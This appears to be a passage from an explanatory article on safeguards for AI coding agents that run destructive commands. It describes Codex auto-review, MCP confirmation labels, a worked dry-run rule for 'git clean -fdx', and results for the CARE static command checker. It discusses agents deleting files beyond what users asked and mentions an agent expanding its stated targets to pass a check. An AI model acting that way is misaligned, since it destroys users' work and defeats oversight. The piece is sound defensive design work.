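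Codex users can have a second agent handle the approvals. This agent gets the output of earlier commands, which Claude Code leaves out of its own classifier requests, so the reviewer can read a preview that the main agent has run. It can also make its own read-only checks, though OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that it rarely does. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer rejected 90.3% of invented test cases in which agents went too far, including cases with irreversible operations. But it doesn't review commands that the sandbox already allows, which would include the `git clean` above.

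*Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's settings for its own staff, which require the sandbox and turn on automatic review. OpenAI also lets users write rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside the sandbox, based on how the commands begin. Such a rule can stop `git clean`, but it can't take into account how many files the command would delete.

For infrastructure, these rules mostly call for approval and leave the preview to the user or agent, though Claude Code's block on destructive Terraform plans depends on what a plan contains. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, even in auto mode.

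The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard that lets agents use tools supplied by other programs. Under its July 2026 specification, a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call, and applications "should" ask for confirmation. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The specification contains no instruction to list the targets in that confirmation.

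MCP tools can carry labels for whether they only read data and whether their changes are destructive. By default, a tool with no label counts as potentially destructive. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes how an application could use these labels to show the files a tool is about to delete. But according to the post, a tool labeled read-only can still delete files, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. Codex requires approval for a tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only.

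A draft proposal, SEP-1862, would add "preflight checks" to the Model Context Protocol. The July specification already lets a tool pause during a call to ask for missing information or confirmation, as TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* explains. A deletion tool could use this pause to list what it would delete and wait for confirmation.

After the user answers, the application sends the original call again, so the tool should check that the targets still match the approved list. It should also make sure that a repeated call does no extra damage, because MCP doesn't directly enforce this, according to May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency quoted by TinyFish.

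None of these rules makes a dry run compulsory for every destructive command. They rely on approval, isolation and recognising dangerous commands.

### A harness rule for git clean -fdx

Return to the project with an untracked `scratch.txt`, an ignored `settings.env`, and a `drafts` directory containing two chapters and `keys.env`. Add an ignored `build` directory with 1,240 compiled files. The user asks the agent to delete the old build output, and the agent submits `git clean -fdx`. A harness could handle it like this:

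1. **Recognise the command.** The rule accepts a plain `git clean` with its arguments written out. If the line contains variables, pipes or several commands, the harness asks a person.
2. **Derive the preview.** The harness inserts `-n` immediately after `clean` and keeps everything else, giving `git clean -n -fdx`. Adding `-n` at the end can be disastrous. In `git clean -fdx -- drafts -n`, Git treats everything after `--` as a path, so this "preview" would delete `drafts`.
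3. **Run it.** The preview runs in the same directory and under the same account as the real command. The harness sets the output language to English, since Git can translate "Would remove". If the preview fails, the deletion doesn't run.
4. **Expand the directories.** Git prints four lines, two of which are `build/` and `drafts/`. The harness lists the files inside them without following links, which brings the total to 1,245.
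5. **Classify the files.** The table below gives one way to do this.

| Class | How the harness identifies it | Files here |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuildable | In a directory the user has listed as build output | 1,240 in `build` |
| Made by the agent | In the harness's log of files created this session | `scratch.txt` |
| Private settings | Names such as `*.env` | `settings.env`, `drafts/keys.env` |
| Possibly someone's work | Everything else | The two chapters |

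The harness then needs to compare the list with the task. It could ask the agent to name the paths it expects to delete (here, `build`) before showing it the preview, and have a second model check that answer against the user's request. An agent that had already seen the list could expand its answer to match.

The total would be misleading on its own, since more than 99% of the files are ones the user wanted to delete. The harness should apply these rules to every file:

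- Allow the command if every target is within the request and is either rebuildable or made by the agent.
- Ask a person if every target is within the request but some might be irreplaceable.
- Refuse if any target is outside the request, and return the list to the agent.

The harness refuses this command because of the five files outside `build`. The agent can then submit `git clean -fdx -- build`. Its preview lists only `build/`, so the harness allows the command after repeating the preview to check that nothing has changed.

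If the user had instead asked to make the project identical to a fresh copy, the request would cover all 1,245 files. The harness would ask about the two chapters and two settings files, naming them first and summarising the rest in one line. That prompt is much easier to answer than one containing only `git clean -fdx`.

The rule can still fail if the user keeps a handmade file in `build` or if both models misunderstand the request. Moving the files to a holding directory for a week would protect them in either case, if there is enough disk space.

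### When a preview is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a command has a wrong target, *d* the chance that a preview leads someone or something to stop it, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the cost of the preview. Without a preview, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. The preview therefore pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one `git clean` in 1,000 has the wrong target. A person spends 30 seconds reading the preview, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. If the preview exposes 80% of mistakes and the reader notices half of those, *d* is 0.4. An automatic comparison costs a cent and stops 30% of mistakes. All these numbers are invented except the 13.6% refusal rate in the third row, which comes from Anthropic's experiment with testers.

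| Situation | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | *c* | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of a project, person reads | 0.4 | $5 | $0.002 | $0.50 | No |
| A month of unsaved work, person reads | 0.4 | $2,000 | $0.80 | $0.50 | Yes |
| The same, but the reader notices only 13.6% | 0.11 | $2,000 | $0.22 | $0.50 | No |
| The same work, automatic comparison | 0.3 | $2,000 | $0.60 | $0.01 | Yes |
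| The same work with hourly backups, person reads | 0.4 | $50 | $0.02 | $0.50 | No |
| Hourly backups, automatic comparison | 0.3 | $50 | $0.015 | $0.01 | Barely |

"Unsaved" here means not committed or backed up. The automatic comparison is worth doing in more situations than review by a careful reader because it takes so little effort, even though it catches fewer mistakes. Backups make a preview less valuable because they reduce the loss from a mistake.

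The formula leaves out two complications. First, *d* should count only mistakes that nobody would have caught without the preview. If a person would catch 30% of mistakes by reading the command, but catches only 20% after an incomplete preview gives them false assurance, then *d* is −0.1 and the preview makes things worse.

The preview itself may also do damage. A one in 5,000 chance of causing the same $2,000 loss would add $0.40 to its expected cost. The total in the second row would then be $0.90, and the preview would no longer be worth running.

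An average can also understate how much a catastrophic loss matters. A small company might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a tiny chance of losing its only database.

### Checking the text of the command

A static check examines a command without running it, so it works even for programs with no dry run. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a detailed static check of agents' shell commands. The check rewrites each command into a standard form, then scores what the command does, which paths it affects, whether it matches known dangerous patterns, and how it is structured. The first three scores each count for 30% of the total and the last for 10%.

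CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or above. In between, it blocks a command if there is strong evidence of danger and otherwise sends it to a language model to assess. For example, a command that scores 0.6 for what it does and zero for everything else gets 0.18 overall, which is in the middle range.

The main test used 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe. These are the results for CARE and for a language model judging every command:

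| Method | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE without the model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the model | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |
| Language model alone | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.90 ms |

CARE was fast and rarely blocked safe work, but it missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 safe ones. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, it would correctly block about 8 commands and wrongly block about 91.

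Another test used 600 commands that a language model had written in response to harmful requests. Without a check, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE reduced this to 37.3% without its model and 52.5% with it. The rate was higher with the model because it approved some commands that the fixed rules would have blocked. The version without the model therefore seems better where a missed deletion is much worse than an interruption.

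Most of the dangerous commands in the main test came from collections of attacks, so the results may not apply to honest mistakes. CARE also doesn't receive the user's request or list the files in a project, so it would give `git clean -fdx` the same score in a fresh copy as in a directory with a month of unsaved work. A static check is good at stopping commands that are almost always wrong, such as deleting the home directory, while a preview is more useful for commands that are sometimes right.

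### Which commands should a rule cover?

A rule that agents must preview every destructive command is easy to state, and it would cover commands that nobody thought to list. But it would force agents to run previews that are unsafe or meaningless, and to preview deleting files they created a minute earlier. Users who found this tedious would probably turn off the previews, along with more useful checks.

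Agents should have to preview a command only when it is hard to undo and someone has tested its preview. `git clean`, `rsync --delete` and `terraform destroy` are good candidates if the harness lists what each directory contains and compares the result with the task. The list of commands that require a preview should name exact subcommands and versions, because the OpenShift defect affected one subcommand of a program whose other dry runs worked. The harness should enforce the rule, since agents can too easily forget an instruction and most tools can't compare their targets with the user's request.

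Some commands still have no trustworthy preview. For local files, the harness can run the command in isolation with a tool such as `try`. For a remote database, it is usually safer to give the agent an account that can't delete anything and have a person carry out the rare deletion. Restricted permissions work even if nobody reads a preview, but they can't protect files in a directory where the agent needs to delete things.

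Backups should come before any preview rule because they help with mistakes that no list would reveal, including deletions that everyone approved. They need to be stored where the agent can't delete them, and someone has to test that they can be restored. A nightly backup can still miss a day's work, so a preview is worthwhile for recent files. If a command has no trustworthy preview, can't run in isolation and would delete something with no backup, the harness should stop and ask a person, even if the agent has to wait until morning.
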